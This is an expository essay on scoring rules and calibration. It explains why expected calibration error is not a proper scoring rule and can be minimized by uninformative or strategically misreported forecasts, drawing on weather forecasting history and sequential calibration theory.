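# Why calibration error is not a proper scoring rule, and what optimizing it rewards

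## Scoring one forecast and checking the calibration of many

A probability forecast gives the chance of an event, such as a 70% chance of rain tomorrow. A single outcome is little evidence of whether the forecast was good, because a day with a 70% chance of rain can still be dry. Meteorologists and statisticians have two main ways to deal with this. A scoring rule gives each forecast a score based on the outcome, and the forecaster's record is the average score. A calibration measure compares the stated probabilities with the outcomes across many forecasts, for example by checking whether it rained on about 70% of the days with a 70% forecast.

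Machine learning has adopted both methods, mostly to judge how far to trust a neural network's probabilities. Its most common calibration measure, expected calibration error, has a well-known weakness. A forecaster who assigns every case the event's overall rate as its probability can reach an error of zero. People usually describe this by saying that expected calibration error "is not a proper scoring rule", which is true, but the phrase covers two different problems. Separating them takes a few definitions and one worked example.

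### Proper scoring rules

The report r is the probability that a forecaster or model states for one case, and the outcome y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. A scoring rule is a function of one report and one outcome. Scores here are losses, so lower is better. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005), a standard treatment of the theory, uses rewards instead, which changes only the sign.

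A forecaster who believes the event has probability p can calculate the expected score of each possible report r by taking p as the probability that y = 1. The scoring rule is proper if no report has a better expected score than r = p, and strictly proper if every other report has a worse one. Under a strictly proper rule, a forecaster who cares only about the score should report p.

The absolute difference between the report r and the outcome is a natural scoring rule, but it is not proper. For a forecaster who believes 0.7, the expected difference is 0.7(1 − r) + 0.3r, or 0.7 − 0.4r, which is smallest at r = 1. The rule therefore rewards someone who is 70% sure for claiming certainty. Accuracy, which depends only on whether the report is on the right side of 0.5, is proper but not strictly proper. At a belief of 0.7, reports of 0.51, 0.7 and 0.99 all have the same expected score.

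The oldest strictly proper rule in wide use comes from weather forecasting. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, proposed scoring each forecast by the squared difference between report and outcome. The average over cases is now the Brier score. Two lines of algebra show that truth minimizes its expected value:

p(1 − r)² + (1 − p)r² = r² − 2pr + p

= (r − p)² + p(1 − p)

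The second term doesn't depend on the report r, and the first is zero only when r = p. A misreport therefore increases the expected penalty by the square of its distance from p.

Brier wanted this property for a practical reason. Forecasters faced with the scoring systems of the day could gain by "hedging" or "playing the system", that is, by studying the score when they should have been studying the weather. The paper's illustration has ten forecasts of rain, with rain on three of the ten occasions. The actual forecasts scored 0.19, while a forecaster who said 30% every time would have scored 0.42. (Brier added up the squared errors for "rain" and "no rain", so in today's two-outcome version the figures are half as large, 0.095 and 0.21.)

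Log loss, the other rule that matters for what follows, is minus the logarithm of the probability given to what happened: −ln r if the event occurs and −ln(1 − r) if it does not, again averaged over cases. Its expected value has slope (r − p)/(r(1 − r)), which is negative below p and positive above it, so the only minimum is at p. Gneiting and Raftery trace the rule back at least to a 1952 paper by Good. In machine learning it is called cross-entropy or negative log-likelihood. It differs from the Brier score mainly in giving confident mistakes a much larger penalty. If the report is 0.99 and the event does not happen, the Brier score is 0.98 and the log loss is about 4.6. If the report is 1, the Brier score is 1 and the log loss is infinite.

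### Calibration and expected calibration error

A forecaster's reports are calibrated if, for every report r the forecaster uses, a fraction r of the cases given that report turn out true. In symbols, P(Y = 1 | R = r) = r. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of 100 predictions at 0.8, of which about 80 should be correct. Calibration is a property of a group of cases that share a report, together with their outcomes, so it makes no sense to ask whether a single report of 0.8 was calibrated.

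Expected calibration error, or ECE, is the average departure from this ideal:

ECE = Σ P(R = r) × | P(Y = 1 | R = r) − r |

The sum is over the distinct reports the forecaster makes, with each gap between report and frequency weighted by how often that report occurs. This is the population version, which assumes the true frequencies are known.

A neural network's reports are decimals that hardly ever repeat, so each value may have only one case. Guo and colleagues therefore divide the range from 0 to 1 into M bins of equal width. They find the absolute gap between the average report and the observed frequency in each bin, then average these gaps, weighting each bin by its share of the cases. Others square the gaps. *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (Matta, Naphade and Zou, 2026) uses the square root of the average squared gap over 20 bins. These measures give different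 values for a miscalibrated forecaster, but all are zero for a forecaster who always reports the base rate.

ECE is popular because it is easy to interpret. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), a textbook, notes that ECE lies between 0 and 1 and directly measures deviation from perfect calibration, whereas a log loss can be any size and is hard to interpret by itself. A Brier score is also hard to interpret by itself, because it includes the term p(1 − p) however good the forecaster is.

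### Confidence as a forecast about oneself

A model's answer being right is an event, just as rain is, and the model's confidence is its reported probability for that event. Guo and colleagues define a classifier's confidence as the probability that the predicted class is correct. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, do the same for language models that state their confidence as a number. Each response contains a chain of reasoning, an answer and a confidence between 0 and 1, and an automatic checker marks the answer right or wrong. Matta and colleagues interpret the confidence as the fair price of a contract that pays one dollar if the answer is correct.

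The number can be the probability the model assigns to the words of its answer, or a figure the model writes out when asked. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, also count behavior such as hedging or declining to answer as a signal of confidence, and stress that a model can be well calibrated on one of these signals and badly on another. The mathematics requires only a reported probability and a right-or-wrong mark for each answer.

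In rain forecasting, the base rate (the overall fraction of cases that turn out true) depends on the climate, whereas for a model's answers it is the model's own average accuracy. Two models answering the same questions can therefore have different base rates.

### Three forecasters and 1,000 questions

Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions. It has a 90% chance of being right on each of the 500 easy questions and a 50% chance on each of the 500 hard ones, so the base rate of correct answers is 70%. Three forecasters each attach a confidence to every answer. They can be thought of as three versions of the model that give identical answers and differ only in the confidence they state.

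Forecaster A can tell the easy questions from the hard ones and reports the true probability for each, 0.9 for easy and 0.5 for hard. B reports 0.7 for every question. C can also tell the two kinds apart but is overconfident, reporting 0.95 for easy questions and 0.60 for hard ones.

| Forecaster | Reports (easy, hard) | Population ECE | Brier score | Log loss | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9, 0.5 | 0 | 0.170 | 0.509 | 0.738 |
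| B | 0.7, 0.7 | 0 | 0.210 | 0.611 | 0.5 |
| C | 0.95, 0.60 | 0.075 | 0.176 | 0.530 | 0.738 |

ECE ranks A and B joint first and C last. The Brier score and log loss both rank B last, with C not far behind A. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher report than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. It depends only on the order of the reports, so C's overconfidence doesn't affect it. B gets 0.5, which means no discrimination.

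The formula for the expected Brier score accounts for its column. B is 0.2 away from the truth on every single question, and 0.2 squared is 0.04, exactly B's excess over A. C is off by 0.05 on half the questions and by 0.10 on the other half, for an average squared miss of about 0.006. B's reports are further from the truth than C's on both kinds of question. They escape ECE because B is too low on the easy questions and too high on the hard ones, by the same amount, and both kinds sit in one group under the report 0.7, where the errors cancel. (A decomposition of the Brier score from the weather literature gives separate names to the two kinds of loss.)

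Every strictly proper score ranks A ahead of B, because A reports the true probability on both the easy and the hard questions and B does so on neither. The order of B and C depends on the score. Gneiting and Raftery describe how proper scores differ in the weight they put on different parts of the probability scale, and a strictly proper score that penalized errors between 0.9 and 0.95 heavily enough would rank B ahead of C. The Brier score and log loss do not come close to doing so.

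*Trustworthy Machine Learning* points out that building B takes only the prior probability of being correct, and warns that people can use this trick to win benchmarks. *JUCAL* (2026), a paper on uncertainty in classifiers, describes a version for problems with many classes. It replaces the top probability on every case with the model's average accuracy and fills in the other classes with smaller random numbers. The model's answers stay the same and its ECE falls to zero, but its information about individual cases is lost. B's score also doesn't show whether B lacks A's knowledge or has it and withholds it.

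B's ECE of zero also depends on the mix of questions. If the next batch is 80% hard, the base rate drops to 58% and B's ECE rises to 0.12, while A's stays at zero. Matta and colleagues point out more generally that calibration is a property of a forecaster on a particular distribution of questions, and that being calibrated on the whole distribution doesn't guarantee being calibrated on any part of it.

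### Hedging halfway

"Hedging" often means moving forecasts toward 50%, which ECE does not reward in general. A constant forecast of 0.5 on these 1,000 questions has an ECE of 0.2 and a Brier score of 0.25, both worse than B's. A constant forecast is calibrated only when it equals the base rate, so a forecaster hedging to lower ECE would move toward the base rate, which need not be 0.5.

Even there, population ECE rewards only a complete move from A to B. Halfway between them, the reports are 0.8 and 0.6, each 0.1 from its true frequency, so the ECE is 0.1. When the reports are 0.701 and 0.699, the ECE is 0.199. It drops to zero when the two reports merge at 0.7. Over the same move, the Brier score rises smoothly from 0.170 to 0.210.

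A tiny step toward the truth can therefore raise B's ECE from 0 to 0.199. *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability* (2025) gives an example with two cases and a predictor that reports one half for both. If one case always comes out true and the other never does, the predictor has an ECE of zero. Moving each report even slightly toward the correct answer raises the ECE to nearly one half.

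Binning smooths out the jump in some places but creates a different problem. With only two bins, split at 0.5, the halfway reports of 0.8 and 0.6 both fall in the upper bin. The average report and the frequency of right answers there are both 0.7, so the binned ECE is zero. With ten bins, the same forecaster would have an error of 0.1. A forecaster can therefore hedge partway without penalty if the bins are coarse enough.

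### A statistic of the set

Unlike ECE, the two proper scores are averages of scores for individual reports. The Brier score of 1,000 reports, for example, is the average of 1,000 separate scores.

If a forecaster reports 0.7 for ten cases and all ten turn out true, the frequency is 1 and the calibration error is 0.3. If the forecaster reports 0.7 for ten more cases and four turn out true, the frequency is 0.4 and the error is again 0.3. But across all twenty cases, fourteen are true, so the frequency is exactly 0.7 and the error is zero. If ECE were an average of scores for single reports, the pooled error would also be 0.3. The Brier score is such an average, so its value for all twenty cases, 0.21, is the mean of 0.09 for the first ten and 0.33 for the second ten.

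So ECE is not a proper scoring rule, because it is not a scoring rule at all. *Truthful Calibration Errors for Multi-Class Prediction* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) accordingly defines a calibration measure as a function that takes all n reports and all n outcomes and returns one number.

A forecaster can lower its ECE by making false reports that offset an earlier error. Suppose it reported 0.7 for ten cases, all of which came true, and now faces ten more that it believes have a 40% chance each. If four of these come true, honest reports of 0.4 leave an overall ECE of 0.15, because the old error of 0.3 still applies to half the cases. Reports of 0.7 bring the ECE to zero, because 14 of the 20 cases given that value came true. This is possible because a report's effect on ECE depends on the other reports that share its value. Under the Brier score, reports on the new cases can't change the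 scores for the old ones.

### Ties in the population, losses in the sample

Lu and colleagues call a measure on a whole set of forecasts truthful if reporting every true probability gives the lowest expected value. Propriety is the same condition for a score on a single forecast. Whether ECE is truthful depends on whether it is computed on the population or a finite sample, and discussions often don't distinguish the two.

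No forecaster can get a lower population ECE than one who reports the true probabilities. If every report is the true probability, then the cases that share a report of r come true at rate r, so every gap is zero and so is the ECE. But the base-rate forecaster also has an ECE of zero, as does anyone who merges some groups of cases and reports the average probability for each merged group. Population ECE therefore resembles accuracy in the earlier example, because honest reporting gets the best possible score but other policies can match it.

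In a finite sample, a truthful forecaster can have a higher ECE than one who gives every question the same forecast, because observed frequencies differ from the true ones by chance and ECE counts each difference as error. On 1,000 fresh questions, 500 of each kind, A's expected ECE is about 0.014 and B's is about 0.010, even though neither forecaster is actually miscalibrated. A does worse because ECE counts the deviations in its two groups of 500 separately, while in B's single group of 1,000 they can partly cancel. This disadvantage grows with the number of different values a truthful forecaster uses, since each value then has fewer cases behind it.

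A does not need bad luck for this to happen. Hartline, Hu and Wu (2025), in *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure*, prove that replacing all of a forecaster's reports with their average never increases the measured ECE, or the other calibration measures in use before theirs, whatever the outcomes are. They also note that the Brier score cannot simply replace these measures because, although it is truthful, it does not shrink toward zero for a calibrated forecaster as the sample grows. A's Brier score stays near 0.170 however many questions the model answers, and a reader who saw only that figure could not tell whether A was calibrated.

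## Weather forecasting, 1950 to 1985: calibration separated from resolution

A weather forecaster can use Forecaster B's method by looking up how often it rains in a town and reporting that frequency every day. Over the long run, the reports will be calibrated. Meteorologists call this long-run frequency the climatology. Between 1950 and 1985, meteorologists and a few statisticians worked out how to score forecasters without giving them an incentive to misreport, and how to split the score so that resolution, which a climatology forecaster lacks, is measured separately from calibration.

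### Reports that differ from judgments

By the time Brier proposed the squared-error score, meteorologists had been arguing for more than half a century about how to verify forecasts. He thought it was generally hard or impossible to design a score that had no undesirable influence on forecasters, but that it seemed possible when they stated their forecasts as probabilities.

In 1967 the meteorologists Allan Murphy and Edward Epstein defined "hedging" as reporting a probability that differs from the forecaster's own judgment. This is broader than the everyday sense because it includes exaggeration as well as caution. By then hedging mattered in practice, because the US National Weather Service had begun issuing rain probabilities to the public nationwide in 1965, as *Probability Forecasting in Meteorology* (1984) recounts.

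Rescaling a proper score can accidentally make it improper. Meteorologists often express a forecaster's record as a skill score, which is 1 minus the ratio of the forecaster's Brier score to that of climatology. If this ratio is calculated separately for each day in a place where it rains on 20% of days, climatology's squared error is 0.64 on a wet day and 0.04 on a dry one, so dividing by it makes the forecaster's errors on dry days count 16 times as much. A forecaster who believes the chance of rain is 50% then gets the best expected score by reporting about 6%. In 1973 Murphy found that one form of skill score could encourage considerable hedging. A form calculated over a whole collection of forecasts encouraged much less, and was approximately strictly proper for collections of 100 or more.

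### Sorting and labeling

Brier also saw that even good calibration would not show how useful forecasts were. He grouped 85 rain forecasts by stated probability and compared each group with what happened. Rain followed 7% of the forecasts below 20%, but only half of the forecasts of 80% or more, so the forecaster needed to adjust the scale. To judge usefulness, Brier wrote, one also had to know how often the forecaster used each part of the scale, and the most useful forecasts were generally those near the extremes.

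By the early 1960s meteorologists were describing probability forecasting as two jobs, sorting occasions into classes by how likely rain is and then labeling each class with a probability. In the running example of 1,000 questions, A sorts the easy questions from the hard ones and labels both groups correctly. C sorts them equally well but labels them badly. B puts all the questions in one class and labels it correctly.

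Murphy's partition of the Brier score, also published in 1973, measures the two jobs separately. Take all the cases that share a report r, and let f be the fraction of them that turn out true. The algebra that showed the Brier score to be proper works here too, with the observed frequency f in place of the belief p:

average of (r − y)² within the group = (r − f)² + f(1 − f)

Let w be the group's share of all cases. Averaging over the groups gives

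Brier score = Σ w(r − f)² + Σ w f(1 − f)

This two-part version was already known in the 1960s. To get Murphy's version, bring in the base rate b, which is the average of f over all the cases. The average of a squared quantity equals the square of its average plus its variance, so Σ w f² = b² + Σ w(f − b)². Substituting this into the last term gives

Σ w f(1 − f) = b(1 − b) − Σ w(f − b)²

and therefore

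Brier score = Σ w(r − f)² − Σ w(f − b)² + b(1 − b)

= reliability − resolution + uncertainty

Reliability is the average squared gap between report and frequency, so despite the name, a larger value is worse and a reliable forecaster has a reliability term of zero. Resolution is the variance of the frequencies attached to the different reports. It has a minus sign because spreading the groups apart improves the score. Uncertainty depends only on how often the event happens, which a weather forecaster can't control. But when the event is a model's own answer being right, changing the answers can change the uncertainty term.

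| Forecaster | Reliability | Resolution | Uncertainty | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (0.9, 0.5) | 0 | 0.04 | 0.21 | 0.170 |
| B (0.7, 0.7) | 0 | 0 | 0.21 | 0.210 |
| C (0.95, 0.60) | 0.006 | 0.04 | 0.21 | 0.176 |

*Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition* (Siegert) shortens Murphy's long derivation by comparing three sets of forecasts: the ones the forecaster issued, the same forecasts with each label replaced by the observed frequency f, and climatology. Reliability is the improvement in Brier score from the issued forecasts to the corrected ones, and resolution is the improvement from climatology to the corrected ones. Correcting C turns it into A and improves its Brier score by 0.006. Correcting B changes nothing, because B's only label already equals the observed frequency.

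This is also why someone else can fix C's fault but not B's. Zhu and Ebert note that statistical correction can in principle always fix reliability but cannot improve resolution. Anyone with C's past reports and outcomes can learn to read 0.95 as 0.9 and 0.60 as 0.5, but no amount of data on B's reports will show which questions were easy.

### Why climatology passes

ECE uses the same gaps between r and f as the reliability term, but takes their absolute values instead of squaring them. *Better Uncertainty Calibration via Proper Scores for Classification and Beyond* (Gruber and Buettner, 2022) derives a family of calibration errors from this part of the Brier score by varying the power. None of them includes resolution. A forecaster trying to minimize reliability alone can therefore have any resolution from zero to the most its information allows, which is why climatology passes a calibration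 check.

The partition also explains the jump in ECE described earlier, when a forecaster moves its reports from A's toward B's. At reports of 0.701 and 0.699, the reliability term is 0.0396 and resolution is still 0.04, because the two reports still separate easy questions from hard ones. When the reports merge at 0.7, both terms drop to zero, but the Brier score barely changes, from 0.2096 to 0.21. The forecaster was already nearly as far from the truth as B before the merger, and that error was in the reliability term. After the merger it appears as missing resolution, which calibration error does not measure.

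Resolution would be no better as a sole target. A forecaster who swapped A's probabilities, giving 0.5 to the easy questions and 0.9 to the hard ones, would have the same resolution as A, since resolution depends only on how the forecasts sort the questions. This forecaster's reliability term would be 0.16 and their Brier score 0.33, far worse than B's.

Murphy and Winkler (1977) reported in *Reliability of Subjective Probability Forecasts of Precipitation and Temperature* that forecasters in American programs could give reliable, or well-calibrated, probabilities for rain and for maximum and minimum temperatures. This was an achievement for human judgment, but someone reading probabilities from a climate table could also be reliable. In *Calibeating*, Foster and Hart (2022) recommend testing experts by the Brier score instead of calibration, because expertise lies in sorting cases by how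 likely the event is.

A climate table can fail a calibration check if the weather is unusual during the test. In Brier's example, it rained on three of ten occasions. A constant forecast of 20%, taken from past records, would have scored 0.22 in today's units, against 0.21 for a constant 30%. The extra 0.01 is a reliability term, (0.2 − 0.3)². Brier credited this difference to a forecaster who recognized that the period as a whole would be wetter than normal, even if the forecaster couldn't tell which days would be rainy.

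Both terms are harder to measure on real data than in the example, because f has to be estimated. Siegert analyzed 27 years of forecasts of whether the European summer would be warmer than the previous one. Their Brier score was 0.139. Sorting the forecasts into five bins gave a reliability term of 0.022 and a resolution term of 0.125. Estimating the frequencies with a smooth curve instead gave 0.010 and 0.113. Changing only the estimation method roughly halved the apparent miscalibration.

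If every report is a different number, each group has one case, and f is that case's outcome, 0 or 1. Resolution then equals uncertainty, its maximum, regardless of what the forecaster knows. B could achieve this by adding random digits to the end of each 0.7. The Brier score would hardly change, because the reliability term would rise by almost as much as resolution.

### Refinement, and scores other than Brier's

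Resolution measures how much a forecaster's sorting improves the Brier score. In the early 1980s, the statisticians Morris DeGroot and Stephen Fienberg asked whether one calibrated forecaster could be better than another in a sense that did not depend on that score. They answered with an ordering called refinement. A calibrated forecaster X is at least as refined as another, Y, if, for every probability p that Y reports, X's reports average p over the same cases. A is more refined than B in this sense because A's reports average 0.7 over the questions that B labels 0.7.

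*Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores* (Bröcker, 2008) explains refinement in terms of imitation. A more refined forecaster can use its own reports, and perhaps some random draws, to produce forecasts with the same statistical properties as those of a less refined one. A can imitate B by reporting 0.7 every time, but B cannot imitate A. Under every strictly proper score, the more refined of two calibrated forecasters has the better expected score.

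Many pairs of forecasters cannot be ordered this way. Suppose a fourth forecaster, D, uses different information to identify 250 answers that are certain to be right, but knows only that 60% of the other 750 are. It reports 1 and 0.6, and is calibrated. Neither A nor D can imitate the other, because no mixture of 0.9s and 0.5s averages 1 and no mixture of 1s and 0.6s averages 0.5. Which one ranks higher therefore depends on the score. A has the better Brier score, 0.170 against 0.180, while D has the better log loss, 0.505 against 0.509, because log loss gives more credit for D's certainty. Bröcker also points out that when forecasters are miscalibrated, even a refinement ordering doesn't settle their ranking, since poor probability labels can cancel out the advantage of better sorting.

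DeGroot and Fienberg showed that a split like Murphy's exists for every strictly proper score when there are two possible outcomes. Bröcker, who thought few atmospheric scientists knew their result, gave the general form for any finite number of outcomes. It replaces Murphy's squares with entropy and divergence. The entropy of f is the expected score for reporting f when the event has frequency f, which is the best expected score possible. The divergence of r from f is the extra expected penalty for reporting r instead. It is never negative if the score is proper, and it is zero only when r = f if the score is strictly proper.

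Within a group, the expected score is the entropy of f plus the divergence of r from f. A forecaster who reported the base rate b would instead get the entropy of f plus the divergence of b from f. Averaged over all the groups, this base-rate score is just the entropy of b, because for a fixed report the expected score is linear in f. Subtracting one average from the other gives

expected score = average divergence of r from f − average divergence of b from f + entropy of b

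These terms are again reliability, resolution and uncertainty. For the Brier score, the divergence is (r − f)² and the entropy is f(1 − f), which recovers Murphy's formula. Gruber and Buettner later extended the result beyond categories to forecasts of other quantities, under some additional conditions.

For log loss, the entropy is the usual −f ln f − (1 − f) ln(1 − f), and the divergence is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. Resolution becomes the mutual information between report and outcome, which is the average reduction in uncertainty about the outcome from learning the report. In the running example, the 70% base rate has an entropy of 0.611 nats (the unit of information when logarithms are natural). Knowing A's report lowers this to an average of 0.509 nats, the mean of 0.325 for the easy half of the questions and 0.693 for the hard half. A's reports therefore provide about 0.10 nats,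 or 0.15 bits, of information per question. B's reports provide none. C's provide exactly as much as A's, but miscalibration adds 0.021 nats to C's average loss.

### Seidenfeld's objections

In 1985 the philosopher Teddy Seidenfeld concluded that calibration is mostly not a reason to trust one person's probabilities over another's. In the long run, with feedback on past outcomes, a calibration test fails to distinguish between forecasters. Dawid had proved in *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* that a forecaster with coherent probabilities already expects to be calibrated, so two coherent forecasters who disagree can each be nearly certain of passing.

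Seidenfeld objected that, in the short run, a calibration score is improper and encourages hedging. It gives a forecaster an incentive to ignore relevant evidence and report the more predictable frequency of some larger class of cases. Suppose a forecaster believes it has a 90% chance of answering one question correctly and a 50% chance on another. If it reports both beliefs, its expected ECE is 0.34, because each report is in its own group and is compared with a single outcome of 0 or 1. If it reports 0.7 for both, its expected ECE is 0.27.

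Seidenfeld also warned against drawing calibration curves without considering how the questions are connected. If ten answers all depend on the same fact, and the forecaster gives each a 70% chance, either all ten will be right or none will. The observed frequency will be 1 or 0, even if 70% was reasonable. Correcting the forecaster's future reports to match that frequency would make them worse.

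These objections apply mainly to using calibration as a score to maximize or as proof that an opinion is sound. Calibration could still be a requirement that forecasters must meet before anyone judges how informative their forecasts are.

### Sharpness subject to calibration

Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery proposed in 2007 that forecasters maximize sharpness subject to calibration. Sharpness is how concentrated the forecast distributions are. It depends only on the forecasts, so it can be measured before any outcome is known. For a yes-or-no event, a convenient measure is the average of r(1 − r), where r is the reported probability. This average is lower for sharper forecasts and zero when every forecast is 0 or 1.

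B meets the calibration requirement but is less sharp than A, with an average r(1 − r) of 0.21 to A's 0.17. These averages are also their Brier scores, because a calibrated forecaster has r = f in every group, which makes the average of r(1 − r) equal to uncertainty minus resolution. Among calibrated forecasters, then, the sharpest has the most resolution and the best Brier score. Calibration has to come first because an uncalibrated forecaster can be sharp simply by being overconfident, which is why C, at 0.144, is sharper than A.

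Bröcker's result gives a theoretical reason for the rule. Under any strictly proper score, the best forecast that can be constructed from a given set of reports replaces each report with the true frequency of the event when that report is issued. This forecast is calibrated and keeps all the resolution of the original reports.

To apply the rule, an evaluator has to compare sharpness as well as check calibration, because sharpness is the part that B fails. This comparison requires a better-informed forecaster than B. The evaluator also needs many cases for each level of report, collected under fairly stable conditions. Otherwise, who qualifies will depend on chance.

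Exact calibration never holds in a finite sample, so the evaluator has to allow some tolerance, which forecasters can exploit. If the rule accepts any ECE up to 0.08, C qualifies with 0.075 and beats A on sharpness. A forecaster who knew the tolerance would do well to exaggerate its confidence until its ECE reached the limit. A strictly proper score has no threshold to exploit. Under the Brier score, exaggerating worsens C's score by 0.006 and looking sharper does not improve it, so A wins. But the Brier score also ranks C ahead of B, whereas an evaluator who insisted on calibration would do so only after someone had corrected C's labels.

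## Forecasting in sequence, 1982 to 2026: calibration without knowledge

Weather forecasters find out whether it rained before they issue the next forecast. This feedback helps an honest forecaster learn, but it also shows any forecaster how far their record is from calibration, so they can choose the next forecast to reduce the gap. Starting in the 1980s, statisticians and game theorists asked how much calibration a forecaster could achieve this way. They found that a forecaster who knows nothing about the weather can make their calibration error as small as they like.

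### What a coherent forecaster expects

Dawid's theorem of 1982 concerns a forecaster who gives a probability of rain each day, with every forecast coming from one probability distribution over everything that might happen, updated after each outcome. An examiner picks a set of days, deciding whether to include each day before seeing its outcome, and compares the average forecast on those days with the fraction that were rainy. Dawid proved that the forecaster must assign probability 1 to the difference between the two shrinking to zero as the set grows. If the examiner picks the days with a forecast near 30%, this is ordinary calibration.

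The theorem holds because each report is the forecaster's best estimate given everything known so far. The forecaster therefore expects the next error to average zero, whatever came before, and expects the errors to cancel in the long run. This reasoning depends on feedback. Kadane and Lichtenstein (1982), in *A Subjectivist View of Calibration*, found that a forecaster who does not learn the outcomes expects to be calibrated only under further conditions. In the earlier example of ten answers that depend on the same fact, a forecaster with feedback would infer the other nine from the first outcome and report 0% or 100% for them instead of 70%.

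Dawid found the theorem troubling because real forecasters are often miscalibrated, yet a coherent forecaster must assign zero probability to being miscalibrated, however bad its record. If past results lead it to treat its own 30% forecasts as 20%, it is no longer coherent. In a comment printed with the paper, Joseph Kadane replied that no finite run of outcomes can contradict a claim about a limit.

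A forecaster can also be calibrated with very little knowledge. One of Dawid's examples is a forecaster who treats the days as independent, with the same unknown chance of rain. After r rainy days in n days, the forecaster reports (r + 1)/(n + 2), which is roughly the frequency so far. If that frequency converges, the forecasts are calibrated, even when the weather has an obvious pattern. For example, if it rains every second day, both the forecasts and the frequency of rain approach 50%. An examiner could expose this forecaster by checking only the days after a rainy day, when it never rains, but an ordinary calibration check does not separate out those days.

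### Weather that defeats any fixed rule

Dawid doubted that any coherent forecaster could be calibrated on every possible sequence, but did not rule it out. Oakes (1985) ruled it out in a one-page paper, *Self-Calibrating Priors Do Not Exist*. Suppose the chance of rain depends on the forecast and always differs from it, for instance 80% when the forecast is 30%, and 30% when the forecast is 70%. Rain then follows about 80% of the 30% forecasts.

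*Forecast-Hedging and Calibration* (Foster and Hart, 2022) gives a simpler version, in which it rains exactly when the forecast is below 0.5. The observed frequency of rain is then 1 for every forecast below 0.5 and 0 for every other forecast, so the ECE is at least 0.5. Any deterministic rule based on the past record fails here, because an adversary who knows the rule can compute each forecast before choosing the weather.

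### Randomized forecasts

In *Asymptotic Calibration* (1998), Foster and Vohra avoided this problem by choosing the forecast partly at random. They proved that such a forecaster can make its expected ECE arbitrarily low, even if an adversary who knows the forecaster's method and the entire history chooses the weather each day. The adversary must, however, choose without seeing that day's random draw. According to Hart (2022), in *Calibrated Forecasts*, journals rejected the paper several times on the grounds that the result could not be true. The paper appeared seven years after the technical report.

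Hart had found a short proof in 1995. It treats forecasting as a game against a "rainmaker" and begins by supposing that the forecaster knows the rainmaker's strategy. The forecaster can then calculate each day's chance of rain and report it, rounded to one of N evenly spaced values. Two sources of error remain:

- Rounding adds at most 1/(2N) to the ECE.
- Chance adds at most ½√(N/T) over T days, because each value has only about T/N days behind it.

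When T = N³, the two are equal and the expected ECE is at most 1/N. With ten values and 1,000 days, the expected ECE is therefore at most 0.1. Total miscalibration, which is T times the ECE, grows no faster than T^(2/3).

Von Neumann's minimax theorem then removes the assumption that the forecaster knows the rainmaker's strategy. In a finite game where both players can randomize, a forecaster who has a good reply to each of the rainmaker's strategies also has a single strategy that is good against all of them. The theorem proves that this strategy exists but does not specify it.

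Foster and Hart describe an explicit method called forecast-hedging. Suppose the forecaster reports multiples of 10% and, for each value, tracks the number of rainy days minus the number the forecasts implied, counting only the days it was forecast. If this difference is zero for some value, the forecaster reports that value. Otherwise there must be two neighboring values where the lower has had too much rain and the upper too little, because 0% can only err with too much rain and 100% with too little.

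Suppose the count is +2 at 60% and −1 at 70%. The forecaster reports 60% with probability 1/3 and 70% with probability 2/3, in inverse proportion to the errors. A rainy day would increase the error at 60% and reduce it at 70%, and a dry day would do the opposite. With these probabilities, the two effects almost cancel in expectation, whatever the weather. The errors therefore grow more slowly than the number of days, and the ECE falls to a small value that depends on the spacing of the forecasts.

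This procedure uses no information about tomorrow's weather, and Foster and Hart call it "backcasting". They suggest that good calibration records may be so common partly because the method is easy. For example, the website FiveThirtyEight checked 107,962 forecasts that gave an event about a 10% chance, and 9% of those events had happened. Foster and Hart do not claim that such forecasters hedge on purpose, and they note that people also judge these forecasters by stricter measures such as the Brier score.

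The forecaster needs randomness because 49.9% and 50.1% count as entirely separate reports. If a calibration measure blends nearby reports smoothly, a deterministic forecaster can pass. For example, if it rains exactly when the forecast is below 50%, the forecaster can issue forecasts just above and just below 50% so that the rainy and dry days average out.

### How fast the error must grow

For two decades, the best guaranteed upper bound on total miscalibration over T forecasts was T^(2/3). The exponent cannot go below 1/2, because even the best forecaster of T fair coin flips will miss the number of heads by about √T. *Stronger Calibration Lower Bounds via Sidestepping* (Qiao and Valiant, 2020) raised this lower bound on the exponent to 0.528. *Breaking the T^(2/3) Barrier for Sequential Calibration* (Dagan, Daskalakis and colleagues, 2024) raised it to 0.54389 and also proved the first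 upper bound with an exponent below 2/3, without giving its value. *Explicit Asymptotic Bounds for Sequential Calibration Beyond T^(2/3)* (Dai and Fishelson, 2026) showed that an exponent of about 0.6629 is achievable. The best possible exponent is still unknown.

One obstacle to proving a higher floor is that honest reporting is not the forecaster's best strategy. In an example from Qiao and Valiant, applied here to 1,000 days, the chance of rain is 10% for the first 100 days, 20% for the next 100, and so on up to 100%. An honest forecaster uses ten different reports and has an expected total miscalibration of about 30, while a forecaster who says 55% every day has about 10. If the number of these fixed-chance periods grows like the cube root of the number of days, T, the honest forecaster's total grows like T^(2/3) and the constant forecaster's like √T.

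An adversary can leave the constant forecaster miscalibrated by changing the weather partway through. After 200 days of 55% forecasts, 110 rainy days were expected, but only about 30 have occurred. If every later day is dry, no later forecast can reduce that error of about 80. Qiao and Valiant based their lower bound partly on this kind of strategy.

### The incentive on a single report

Even a forecaster that knows the true probability of the next event can lower its calibration error by reporting a different one. Suppose it has reported 0.7 for 100 events, and 75 of them happened, five more than those reports implied. The next event has a 0.2 chance of happening.

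If the forecaster reports 0.7, the implied number of successes rises from 70 to 70.7. The gap will be 4.3 if the event doesn't happen and 5.3 if it does, so the expected total miscalibration is 0.8 × 4.3 + 0.2 × 5.3 = 4.5. The honest report is 0.2, which the forecaster hasn't used before. It leaves the old gap at 5 and adds a new gap of 0.2 or 0.8, with an expected size of 0.32, for an expected total of 5.32. The false report therefore has lower expected miscalibration than the honest one, even though its expected Brier penalty is higher, at 0.41 compared with 0.16.

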